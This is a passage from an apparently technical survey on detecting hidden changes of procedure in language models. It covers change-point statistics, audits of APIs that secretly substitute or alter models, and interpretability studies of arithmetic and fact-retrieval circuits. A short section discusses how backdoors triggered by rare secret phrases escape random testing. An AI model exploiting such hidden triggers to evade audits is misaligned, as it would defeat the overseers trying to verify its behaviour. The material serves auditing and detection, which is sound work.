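| Cut after | Violation rate below | Violation rate above | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 4.0% | 14.3% | 4.0 |
| 3 digits | 4.0% | 16.0% | 6.2 |
| 4 digits | 4.0% | 18.4% | 8.3 |
| 5 digits | 4.0% | 22.0% | 10.7 |
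| 6 digits | 7.6% | 22.0% | 8.3 |
| 7 digits | 10.0% | 22.0% | 6.2 |
| 8 digits | 11.7% | 22.0% | 4.0 |

The largest z is at the correct cut, but the six wrong cuts also pass the corrected threshold, because a wrong cut still leaves a higher average rate on one side than on the other. A tester who tried only the cut after three digits would find a highly significant difference and might report a boundary where there is none.

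The search also finds a "change point" in a series that has no jump. Suppose the violation rate climbs steadily by three percentage points per digit, from 2% at two digits to 23% at nine. The best cut is again after five digits, with a z of 7.3. But comparing only five and six digits shows a rise from just 11% to 14%, with a z of 0.9 instead of the 5.4 in the earlier example. The tester should therefore fit a smooth curve as well as a step, and report a sharp boundary only if the step fits clearly better.

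Averaging accuracy across models can hide a sudden drop in one of them. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) gives the accuracy of five models on questions about personal relations at four levels of complexity. The average declines gradually, from 93.0% to 88.2%, 86.0% and 82.4%. One of the five, OpenAI's o3-mini, scores 94.4%, 93.8% and 93.1% and then falls to 84.4%. That looks more like a sudden drop, but with only one level after the fall begins, it could equally be the start of a gradual decline.

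Even a clear step may not mean that the model has switched procedures. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that success on most of its tasks stays fairly stable at low complexity, then drops rapidly past a threshold that depends on the task. The researchers interpret this as reasoning becoming unreliable as complexity grows, which would mean that one procedure breaks down without another taking over. A smooth curve may also hide a gradual change of procedure, as in the shop that phased in its discount.

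The number of tests near a change point limits how precisely it can be located. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a steep fall in reading comprehension at 40–50% of the maximum context length, located using five methods on 1,000 samples. The paper warns that the threshold's precision depends on how densely that range was sampled. Four of the five methods also share a filtering step, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. It makes sense to run widely spaced tests first, then add test pairs around the suspected change point.

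Some levels may also be more informative than others. *Segmenting Human-LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (2026) describes a method for finding where a document switches between human and language-model writing, which gives more weight to more informative sentences. A search along a graded series could likewise give more weight to levels with more pairs or less noise.

### When the model changes during the test

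The model may change before the tester has finished. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints (addresses through which companies offer models to other programs) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

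If a tester runs short sums one week and long sums the next, and the model is updated in between, the effect of the update looks exactly like a regime boundary. Running the lengths in random order prevents this, because the update then affects every length alike.

Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two or more first tokens are tied, or nearly tied, for most probable. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero, so the model should always pick the most probable token. On a tied prompt it still alternates between answers, because of rounding and small variations in how servers do the arithmetic. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one answer. The researchers sampled up to five such prompts 50 times each for reference, and then three times a day.

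This sensitivity can mislead a search for a boundary. Near a tie, a paraphrase can flip the model's answer even if the model goes through the same steps, so a violation there is weak evidence that its procedure changed. In laboratory tests on nine small models, between 105 and 1,182 of 20,000 very short prompts produced such ties, depending on the model. To find a boundary between inputs, the method would have to hold the model fixed and move along a series of related prompts, but its tied prompts are isolated and don't form such a series.

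The same study found that sampling five prompts ten times each detected changes better than sampling one prompt fifty times, with the same total number of samples. For a graded series, this suggests using a limited number of samples to test more pairs, with fewer reruns of each.

To check the result, the tester finally draws 200 new pairs at five digits and 200 at six, and tests only the difference between them, so no correction for multiple cuts is needed. The search is more likely to pick a cut where chance enlarged the difference, so its estimate of the jump tends to be too large. The estimate from the new pairs doesn't have this bias.

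### Tests that compare two versions of a service

Gao and colleagues designed their test for users who suspect that a provider has altered a model, for example by quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten samples per prompt, the median chance of detecting quantized or watermarked versions was 77.4%.

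They then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, including every Perplexity endpoint they tested. Some differed by as much as a different model would have.

To adapt this to search for a boundary between inputs, a tester would send the source and follow-up inputs to one service, instead of sending one prompt to two services. The tester would also need a separate distance for each level. Gao and colleagues average over all their prompts, which is enough to detect a change but not to locate it.

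*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a model's behaviour has drifted from an earlier version. The auditor scores each output for some trait, such as toxicity, and places imaginary bets that the two versions' scores differ, starting with a stake of 1. If the versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the results after every batch of prompts and stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, without raising the risk of a false alarm.

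In one experiment, researchers removed the safety training from three small open models and saved each model at ten stages of the process. On the Llama model, the test detected the change within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of repetitions, even at the stages closest to the original. False alarms stayed below 5%.

The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small shifts don't count. In a translation test, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the size of the shift caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test still distinguished Llama from a model specialised in many languages in nearly every run, after only about 100 samples.

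This tolerance would be useful in a boundary search, where the two streams of scores would come from neighbouring levels of one series instead of two versions of a model. The tester could set the tolerance to the shift between two levels well inside a region, so that an ordinary increase in difficulty would be less likely to trigger the test. The test also needs a scoring rule for the behaviour, which is easy to write for sums and harder for something like deception.

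### Tests for services that mix models

A provider may also answer only some requests with the advertised model and send the rest to a cheaper one. This resembles a hidden regime change, except that the two procedures are separate models.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, allow for a provider that decides whether to use a substitute model based on the prompt. The provider sends prompt x to the substitute with probability q(x). If q jumped from 0 to 1 when prompts passed 1,000 words, the service would have a regime boundary at 1,000 words.

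In this test, the auditor collects one answer to each prompt from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model. The service's answer is then ranked among the others by how unusual its words are for the trusted copy. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. The test pools all prompts into one verdict and doesn't estimate q(x). To locate a boundary, the auditor would order the ranks by prompt length, or whatever feature the graded series varies, and look for the point where they stop being evenly spread.

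Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate what share of requests a service sends to a substitute model. They ask for random digits or strings, because each model's answers are biased in a characteristic way. To imitate a dishonest service, they mixed real responses from 17 models. When 30% of the responses came from a substitute, 80 queries were enough to detect it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. The 85% average covers the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough to audit. When they had samples from the substitute, they estimated its share to within about four percentage points.

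Requests for random digits are all short and similar, so a router that reads the prompt might treat them all alike. Fixed questions have the same weakness. In its comparison of auditing methods, *KBF* (2026) lists LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to eight fixed queries, as unable to detect partial substitution. To look for a prompt length at which routing changes, an auditor could attach the random-digit request to texts of increasing length and estimate the substitute model's share of responses at each length.

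Honest providers also differ in their settings, which causes false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates a shift that affects a whole batch of responses from a few responses that stand out. It fits one temperature to the batch, then counts the responses that are still very improbable under the advertised model. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 test cases. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the method never detected it, even with 400 requests. Versions of the tests by Gao and Zhu, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison.

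Distinguishing a batch from its outliers would also be useful on a graded series. Greater difficulty may make all the answers at a level somewhat less certain, whereas a boundary running through that level would strongly affect the answers to some inputs and leave the rest unchanged.

The tests in *API-TAIL* and those by Zhu and Zhang all need a trusted source of the advertised model's answers. When one network contains two procedures, nobody has a copy that runs only one of them. The full network's probabilities don't help either, because both procedures produce answers typical of that network. A tester then has to compare answers to different inputs, and a metamorphic relation provides a way to do that.

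Testers could first try the whole procedure on services that openly route requests. According to *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026), Amazon Bedrock offers a router that chooses between two models of one family by the predicted difference in quality, and OpenRouter has one that assigns each request one of about 30 task types before choosing a model. If the operator logs these choices, the log shows where the boundaries are, so a tester could run a graded series without seeing the log and then check the result against it.

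The tester would have to choose the router carefully. The same paper cites an evaluation of four open-source routers in which only one router's choice varied materially with the prompt, and another router, at its default setting, sent every task to the weaker model. The method would also succeed more easily on a router than on a single network, because two separate models probably differ more than two procedures that share the same weights.

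### Regions too small to hit by chance

Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as backdoors that ordinary prompts never set off. Random testing struggles with such cases because few, if any, of the sampled prompts trigger the change.

Suppose a model uses a different procedure on a fraction ε of inputs. A random test misses those inputs with probability 1 − ε, and n independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. A 95% chance of at least one hit therefore requires about ln(20)/ε, or roughly 3/ε, tests. That is about 300 tests if the different procedure covers 1% of inputs, and about three million if it covers a millionth.

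A test that hits the region will usually miss the change if the relation usually holds there. Zhang and colleagues give a more general formula for the number of tests needed, ln(1/δ)/(εq), where δ is the accepted chance of a miss and q is the chance that a response from the substitute reveals the substitution. With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.22, the violation rate from the invented example, a tester needs about 13,600 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation from the region.

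Even that assumes the relation never fails outside the region. If it also fails 4% of the time there, a single violation no longer shows that the region exists, and the tester has to detect that the overall rate is 4.018% instead of 4%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss, this takes about 13 million tests, even if the tester knows the 4% rate exactly. In this unfavourable case, the number of tests grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so a region a tenth the size takes a hundred times as many.

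A graded series can need far fewer pairs than random sampling. If the procedure changes once somewhere among 1,000 possible input lengths, the tester can try the middle length, move to the half that must contain the change, and repeat. Ten levels are enough, so at 200 pairs per level the search takes 2,000 pairs instead of 200,000. This shortcut fails if the violations come and go, as they did in V8's quicksort. It also requires the tester to vary the feature that the boundary depends on. Length is an obvious feature to try, but a series of longer and longer sums would not reveal a change triggered by a secret phrase planted during training.

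## Inside the network: how the procedure changes with input size

Researchers who have a model's weights can run the network on short and long inputs and check which of its parts each answer depends on, so they don't have to infer its procedure from its answers. Most of this work uses models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far smaller than today's leading models.

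### How researchers find a circuit

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so any component can influence any later one. Researchers draw these influences as edges in a graph and call a small part of that graph a circuit.

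The simplest way to look for a change in procedure is ablation. The researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how much worse the model's answers become.

Patching replaces a component's output with the output it gave on a different prompt. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use the prompts "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" as an example. They run the model on the second prompt and save every component's output. Then they run it on the first, swap in one saved output, and measure how far the probability moves from 158 towards 38. If it moves a lot, the answer depends on what that component computes.

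Patching requires a separate run for each component and prompt, which soon takes too much compute. Many studies therefore use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from gradients (how fast the model's output changes as each component's output changes).

To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. This score is called faithfulness, and a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. A circuit can score high even if it contains more than one procedure. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted one circuit from a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions,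 so the two tasks rely on different parts of the network.

Someone who pools short and long inputs and extracts a single circuit could miss a regime boundary within the data. It is safer to extract one circuit for each input size and compare them.

### Adding longer numbers

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, did this for addition in gemma-2-2b, a Google model with two billion parameters. Each prompt had the form "a + b =" and followed three worked examples. Each number had one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths.

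The model's graph has over 79,000 edges. For each subtask, Sun gave every edge e a score:

c(e) = E[L(Mₑ(x), y) − L(M(x), y)]

Here L measures the model's error on problem x with correct answer y, M is the full model, Mₑ is the model with edge e ablated, and E is the average over the subtask's problems. The score is the average increase in error when edge e is ablated. Sun estimated these scores by attribution patching and calls the full list a soft circuit, because it gives every edge a degree of importance instead of sorting edges into "in" and "out".

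To compare two subtasks, Sun ranked the edges by importance in each and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Sun calls a model circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between pairs of subtasks stays above a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

When Sun grouped subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6, the 64 subtasks formed roughly five families:

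- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

Sun then measured accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask. The model generally did better when the longer number came first. For some pairs of lengths, swapping the numbers changed accuracy by more than 20%.

Such a gap puts a lower limit on how often the swapped-addition relation, a + b = b + a, fails. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right in one order and 70% in the other. The two answers differ whenever only one of them is right, so at least 20% of the pairs must violate the relation. At most 40% can, because both answers are right for at least 60% of the pairs. In general, if the two accuracies are p and q, the violation rate is at least |p − q|. Sun didn't count violations pair by pair, but gaps of this size mean the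 relation often fails for those lengths.

The relation is weakest for sums where one number is longer than the other, which are also the sums the model computes with different circuits depending on the order of the numbers. Accuracy drops steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different families, such as from adding two six-digit numbers to adding a six-digit and a seven-digit number, but it declines smoothly within a family. For the same-length and single-digit families, Sun fitted exponential curves that explain over 99% of the variation in accuracy.

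### Whether the circuits explain the errors

Sun calls the finding a "potential causal link", and the evidence is indeed a correlation, from one model. The number of families also depends heavily on the threshold, rising from one at 0.4 to 64 as the threshold approaches 1. About 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so a threshold of 0.6 is near the start of the range where the number rises fastest.

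The split that matters most for swapping is less fragile. Subtasks with a longer first number separate from those with a longer second number as soon as the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.53. Sun also mapped the soft circuits with t-SNE, which places similar items close together and needs no such threshold. The families again formed separate groups, but this is limited evidence because t-SNE can show clumps in data that has none.

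A more serious gap is that Sun doesn't report how well two soft circuits agree when they come from different samples of the same subtask. The problem resembles self-disagreement. Without that figure, nobody can say how far below 1 a correlation must fall before it indicates a real difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give some reason for concern. They ran two circuit-finding methods on the same examples, with tasks that included addition and models that included the one Sun used. The two methods' importance scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. (They scored whole components on single examples, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Sun's.)

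They also found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were barely specific to their task. With one of the two methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Sun takes the single family at 0.4 as a sign that all 64 subtasks share a set of components for arithmetic. However, the model may need those components for almost any task, not just arithmetic.

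Even if the families are real, the different circuits may not cause the errors. For example, sums with a longer second number could be rarer in the training text, and that rarity might both lower accuracy and lead the model to learn a different circuit for them. Poor performance could also make the importance scores noisier and so reduce the correlation.

Another of Sun's experiments shows that different circuits don't always come with violations. In it, phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, evaluated logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the result, but it reduced phi-1.5's accuracy by 40% and made its answers inconsistent. The model also used significantly different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the result, so a competent model should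 treat the two versions differently. The model used different circuits here too, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

The closest thing to an intervention in Sun's paper is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On sports questions, this prompting increased both accuracy and circuit stability in two larger models. But it also changes the length and content of the text the model processes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the circuit.

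A better test would ablate the edges that matter only when the second number is longer. Accuracy should then fall on those sums and stay about the same on their swapped versions. An even better test would patch in activity from the swapped sum and check whether the accuracy gap closes. A simpler check needs only the accuracy figures that Sun already has. Swapping a six-digit number plus a seven-digit number gives a sum in the same family, whereas swapping a two-digit number plus a seven-digit number gives a sum in a different family. If the circuits cause the gaps, the gaps should be larger when the swap changes the family. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

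### Worse accuracy from an unchanged procedure

Addition is also a clear example of accuracy falling with input size while the procedure apparently stays the same. People add from right to left, so they know each carry by the time they need it, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, it must already have accounted for the carries from the units into the tens and from the tens into the hundreds.

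*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead. When two numbers are added, the carry into that next column is either 0 or 1. If the column's digits sum to t, the carry out of it is therefore either t/10 or (t + 1)/10, rounded down. For 147 + 293, t is 4 + 9 = 13 and both formulas give 1, so the first digit is certain. For 147 + 255, t is 9 and the formulas give 0 and 1, so the model has to guess.

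With four numbers, the incoming carry can be as high as 3, so the model must guess whenever t ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time for two numbers and 87.8% for four. They treat every possible value of t as equally likely, which isn't quite right. If the digits are random, t is 9 in 10% of two-number sums and ends in 7, 8 or 9 in 30% of four-number sums, so the rule would be right 95% and 85% of the time. In both calculations, accuracy falls as more numbers are added, even though the procedure stays the same.

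On two-number sums, Mistral-7B got the first digit right 94.6% or 97.5% of the time, depending on whether the prompt included a worked example. Gemma-7B scored 97.1% and 98.0%. If the digits are random, that is somewhat better than it could do by guessing on the ambiguous sums, so it may have a little information about the units column. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the final digit from the models' internal state as the models wrote the first digit. The probes were right less than 24% of the time, but guessing would be right only about 10%.

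Baeumel and colleagues found stronger evidence using five sets of 100 sums, designed to test the rule with different patterns of carrying. Both models were less accurate on the first digit in exactly the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, even though one of those sets involves no carrying. Llama-3-8B writes three digits as a single token, so the researchers gave it six-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell in the same way at the boundary between tokens, in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634. The researchers didn't test larger models. Accuracy on sums of eight or more numbers fell below what the rule predicts.

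If the rule is correct, some metamorphic relations will fail where there is no regime boundary. For example, moving 5 from one number to the other turns 147 + 255 into 152 + 250, and both equal 402. The model has to guess on the first sum but not on the second, where the tens digits add up to 10. Half of the guesses on the first sum will be wrong, and each wrong guess violates the relation, even though the model looks one column ahead in both sums.

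Swapping the two numbers leaves every column's sum unchanged, so the one-digit lookahead rule guesses on both 147 + 255 and 255 + 147. Its two answers would often differ, but no more often than the answers from two runs of the same sum, so the excess disagreement would be zero. One-digit lookahead alone therefore can't explain the gaps that Sun found between a sum and its swapped version, and something else in gemma-2-2b must depend on the order.

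### Hundreds of small rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in finer detail, mainly in Llama3-8B, using numbers small enough that each was a single token. They found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance, then examined the individual neurons in its MLP blocks. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to compute the answers.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls in a certain interval. For 226 − 68, many rules each raise the probability of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and assigned 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

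Ablation supports this account. Disabling all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems their rule applied to, and by less on others. The model still solved most of the problems, partly because other rules also supported the right answer. When it made mistakes, it still had relevant rules, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

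A bag of rules makes regimes hard to count. Each rule applies to its own set of inputs, so almost any change to a problem switches some neurons on and others off. For example, 227 − 69 and 226 − 68 have the same answer, 158. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 should respond to both problems, but the rules for even numbers should apply only to 226 and 68. As with patterns of active units, counting every such difference would put boundaries almost everywhere. If adding up the votes of all the rules counts as one procedure, there may be no boundaries at all. It would be more useful to draw a boundary where many rules switch on or off together, or where inputs are no longer covered by any rule.

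Later work on a closely related model describes a more unified mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same compact addition circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It adds that this circuit divides into several parallel computations that identify the answer only in combination. Rai and colleagues also found little sign of separate mechanisms for addition in the instruction-tuned version of this model. They compared five pairs of addition datasets that differed in features such as complexity. In three pairs, the circuit found for each dataset also worked on the other, while in the remaining two, only one of the circuits did. But they too used only numbers that fit in a single token, so they couldn't have seen what happens as numbers grow to eight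 digits.

### Finding one fact among many

Size can also mean the number of facts that a model must keep track of. Suppose a text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identified three ways in which language models find the answer:

- The positional mechanism notes that Tim is in the fourth statement and returns the item in the fourth statement.
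- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" to find the item that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

On an ordinary question all three give "tea", so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. To separate them, the researchers wrote a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They saved the model's internal state at the end of this question and patched it into the run on the first text. The positional mechanism then points to the second statement, which gives "jam" in the first text. The lexical mechanism looks for Ann and gives "ale", and the reflexive mechanism points to "pie". The model's new answer indicates which mechanism it used.

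The tests used lists of up to 20 statements. Near the beginning and end of a list, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone. In the middle of a 20-statement list, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. The other two mechanisms mattered more there, and many of the remaining answers came from statements close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to. The positional mechanism still located roughly the right part of the list, but it could no longer pick out a single statement.

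This happened in nine models from three families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models were tested on two tasks, and two of the models were tested on all ten.

Longer lists also make longer texts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the longest. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of facts mattered more than the length of the text. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one became nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first statement.

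To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give each statement i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The three mechanisms point to statements i_P, i_L and i_R. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring statements. Its width σ depends on the position. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms therefore each raise the score of only the statement they point to, by a weight that depends on that statement's position. Converting the scores into probabilities gives a prediction of the model's answer.

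The researchers fitted this formula to patching results from gemma-2-2b-it and tested it on held-out combinations of positions. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the predictions scored about 0.95. A formula with only the positional mechanism, pointing at one exact statement, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by treating every statement as equally likely.

The corresponding metamorphic relation is that reordering the statements should not change the answer. A tester could move the statement about Tim from first place to tenth, which would shift the model from mostly positional retrieval to a mixture of mechanisms. But the relation would usually hold, because in unpatched text all three mechanisms point to the same statement. In one of the experiments, the model answered 98% of questions correctly before any intervention. The regime change is hidden because a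 large shift inside the network has almost no effect on the answers.

The few errors could still indicate whether the positional mechanism is losing precision. If it is, wrong answers should tend to come from statements next to the right one. A tester can check this without looking inside the model, since the text contains the right answers. The probabilities of neighbouring items might show the same pattern before the model makes any mistakes.

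The change from one mechanism to another is gradual, with no single switching point in the list. Rai and colleagues found a similar gradient when they extracted circuits from Qwen2.5-7B for questions about each of the first eight items in a list. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of their combined edges, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. The first-position circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first item but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

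These models change procedure gradually, like the shop that phased in its bulk discount. A tester could place the boundary where the positional mechanism's share falls below half, but a different cut-off would put it elsewhere. Reporting how the share changes along the list, and over how many positions, would be more informative.

### Models whose algorithms are known

Researchers studying a commercial language model must work out which procedures it might use before they can look for a switch between them. Small models trained on artificial tasks make this easier. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and the number of different chains in training ranged from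 4 to 2,048. The network had to predict what came next from part of a sequence.

Four algorithms explained most of what the networks did. Each counts either how often each state appears or which state follows which. It then either uses those counts to work out which of the training chains the sequence resembles, or ignores the training chains and predicts directly from the counts.

To find out which statistics a network used, the researchers shuffled the order of the states in its input. Shuffling preserves how often each state appears but destroys information about which state follows which. If the network's estimated transition probabilities barely changed, it was relying on state frequencies, whereas a large change meant it was using the order.

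This is in effect a metamorphic test, although Park and colleagues don't call it one. The relation is that shuffling the context should not change the estimates. Like the relation for tied records in V8's sorting function, it distinguishes two procedures but isn't a requirement for correctness, and a good predictor ought to violate it. The researchers could design the test because they already knew which algorithms were plausible.

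A second test measured whether the network's predictions were closer to the chains it had trained on than to a fresh set of random chains. Together, the two tests divided the experimental settings into four phases, each with its own dominant algorithm. Most of those settings vary how long the network trained or on how many chains, so comparing them means comparing different networks. But giving a trained network more or less context can also change which algorithm dominates, which is a regime change in the sense used here.

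The transitions were sometimes sharp, but the algorithms could also blend. Park and colleagues reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly with weighted averages of the four algorithms, and near the boundaries several of them could have substantial weight. In one network, the weights shifted during training and caused sudden changes in performance on new chains. The shifts didn't show up in the error on familiar chains, which declined smoothly, because the competing algorithms predicted those chains about equally well.

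In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) later trained language models to follow a series of rearrangements of objects and give the final order. The models learned one of two algorithms. The first combines neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, layer by layer, until it has the overall result. The second uses parity (whether the result takes an even or odd number of swaps) as a shortcut to rule out half of the possible orders, then works out the rest in much the same way as the first.

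Even the order of the training data could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms. A user who knew the architecture and the training task would still not know which algorithm a given model used.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the sequence lengths they had trained on, then became much less accurate. From overall accuracy alone, both declines might look like a change of procedure. Li and colleagues distinguished the two algorithms by also checking parity. In models with the first algorithm, parity and the exact order started to go wrong at the same length, while in models with the shortcut, parity stayed correct at longer lengths than the exact order did.

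Metamorphic relations could reveal the same difference without labelled answers. Adding the same swap twice at the end of a sequence should leave the final order unchanged, and adding one swap should reverse its parity. At lengths between the two cut-offs, a model with the shortcut should often violate the first relation but still satisfy the second. With the other algorithm, both relations should start to fail at about the same length. A single algorithm that works only up to a certain length can produce either pattern, so neither would require the model to switch algorithms.

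### Puzzles that outgrow the answer

When researchers can't look inside the network, they can argue at length about the same kind of decline. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of discs. Near that number, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

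The paper describes three "regimes" of difficulty. Ordinary models do as well as or better than reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models do better on harder ones, and both fail on the hardest. The paper defines these regimes by performance and doesn't examine the circuits that produced it.

In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen attributed the failures to the test. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. A model that has to list every move can run out of output space, or stop early to stay within the limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible. Under the rules, six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, but the test counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would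 print the Tower of Hanoi moves instead, they did well on a size at which they had previously failed.

The reply explains some of the failures better than others. Models also failed on a river crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so that failure can't be due to a lack of space or an impossible puzzle. Even so, we can't tell from the original results whether the models changed procedure. As the number of discs increases, the answer gets longer and at least one slip becomes more likely. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete the 1,023 moves for 10 discs about 36% of the time and the 32,767 moves for 15 discs almost never, even if it uses the same procedure throughout.

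A better graded series would keep the answer short. The tester could show the model a position partway through the puzzle, ask only for the next move, and repeat this with more and more discs. Renaming the pegs would add a metamorphic relation, since the correct move should stay the same except for the peg names. If violations still rose sharply at a certain number of discs, the length of the answer could not be the cause.

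The models in the dispute date from early 2025 or before, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to where current models fail. Newer models can often write and run code, so they don't need to list thousands of moves. A model that solves three discs by listing the moves and fifteen by writing a program has changed procedure as the puzzle grew. This change is easy to find because the program appears in the model's output.

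## Inside the network: how wording and answer format matter

A user can word the same question in many ways and ask for the answer as a number, a word or a label. Two studies from 2026 examined what changes inside a language model when the wording or the answer format changes. One found different circuits producing answers of the same kind, while the other found conflicting answers that seemed to come from the same underlying judgment.

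### Circuits that depend on the sentence pattern

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, two models with fewer than 200 million parameters each. They used three simple tasks:

- **Agreement:** after "The book on the table", the model should favour a singular verb.
- **Names:** after "When Ann and Joe went to the shop, Joe gave a drink to", it should continue with "Ann".
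- **Years:** after "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13", it should continue with a number above 45.

For each task they took 1,000 prompts built from templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for names and nouns. They found a separate circuit for every prompt and measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped. The measure, called the Jaccard index, is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

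J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two circuits equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no edge in common. Wu and colleagues compared the prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and", which needs a plural verb, and "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular one (as in "The teachers the parent knows are kind"). The circuits in GPT-2 small had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, meaning they shared 164 of the 1,302 edges found in at least one of them. Two random selections of the same sizes from the model's 32,491 edges would share about 17. The circuits therefore have more in common than expected by chance, but most of each one's edges are absent from the other.

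In both models and on all three tasks, the circuits varied with the template. On the agreement task, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them.

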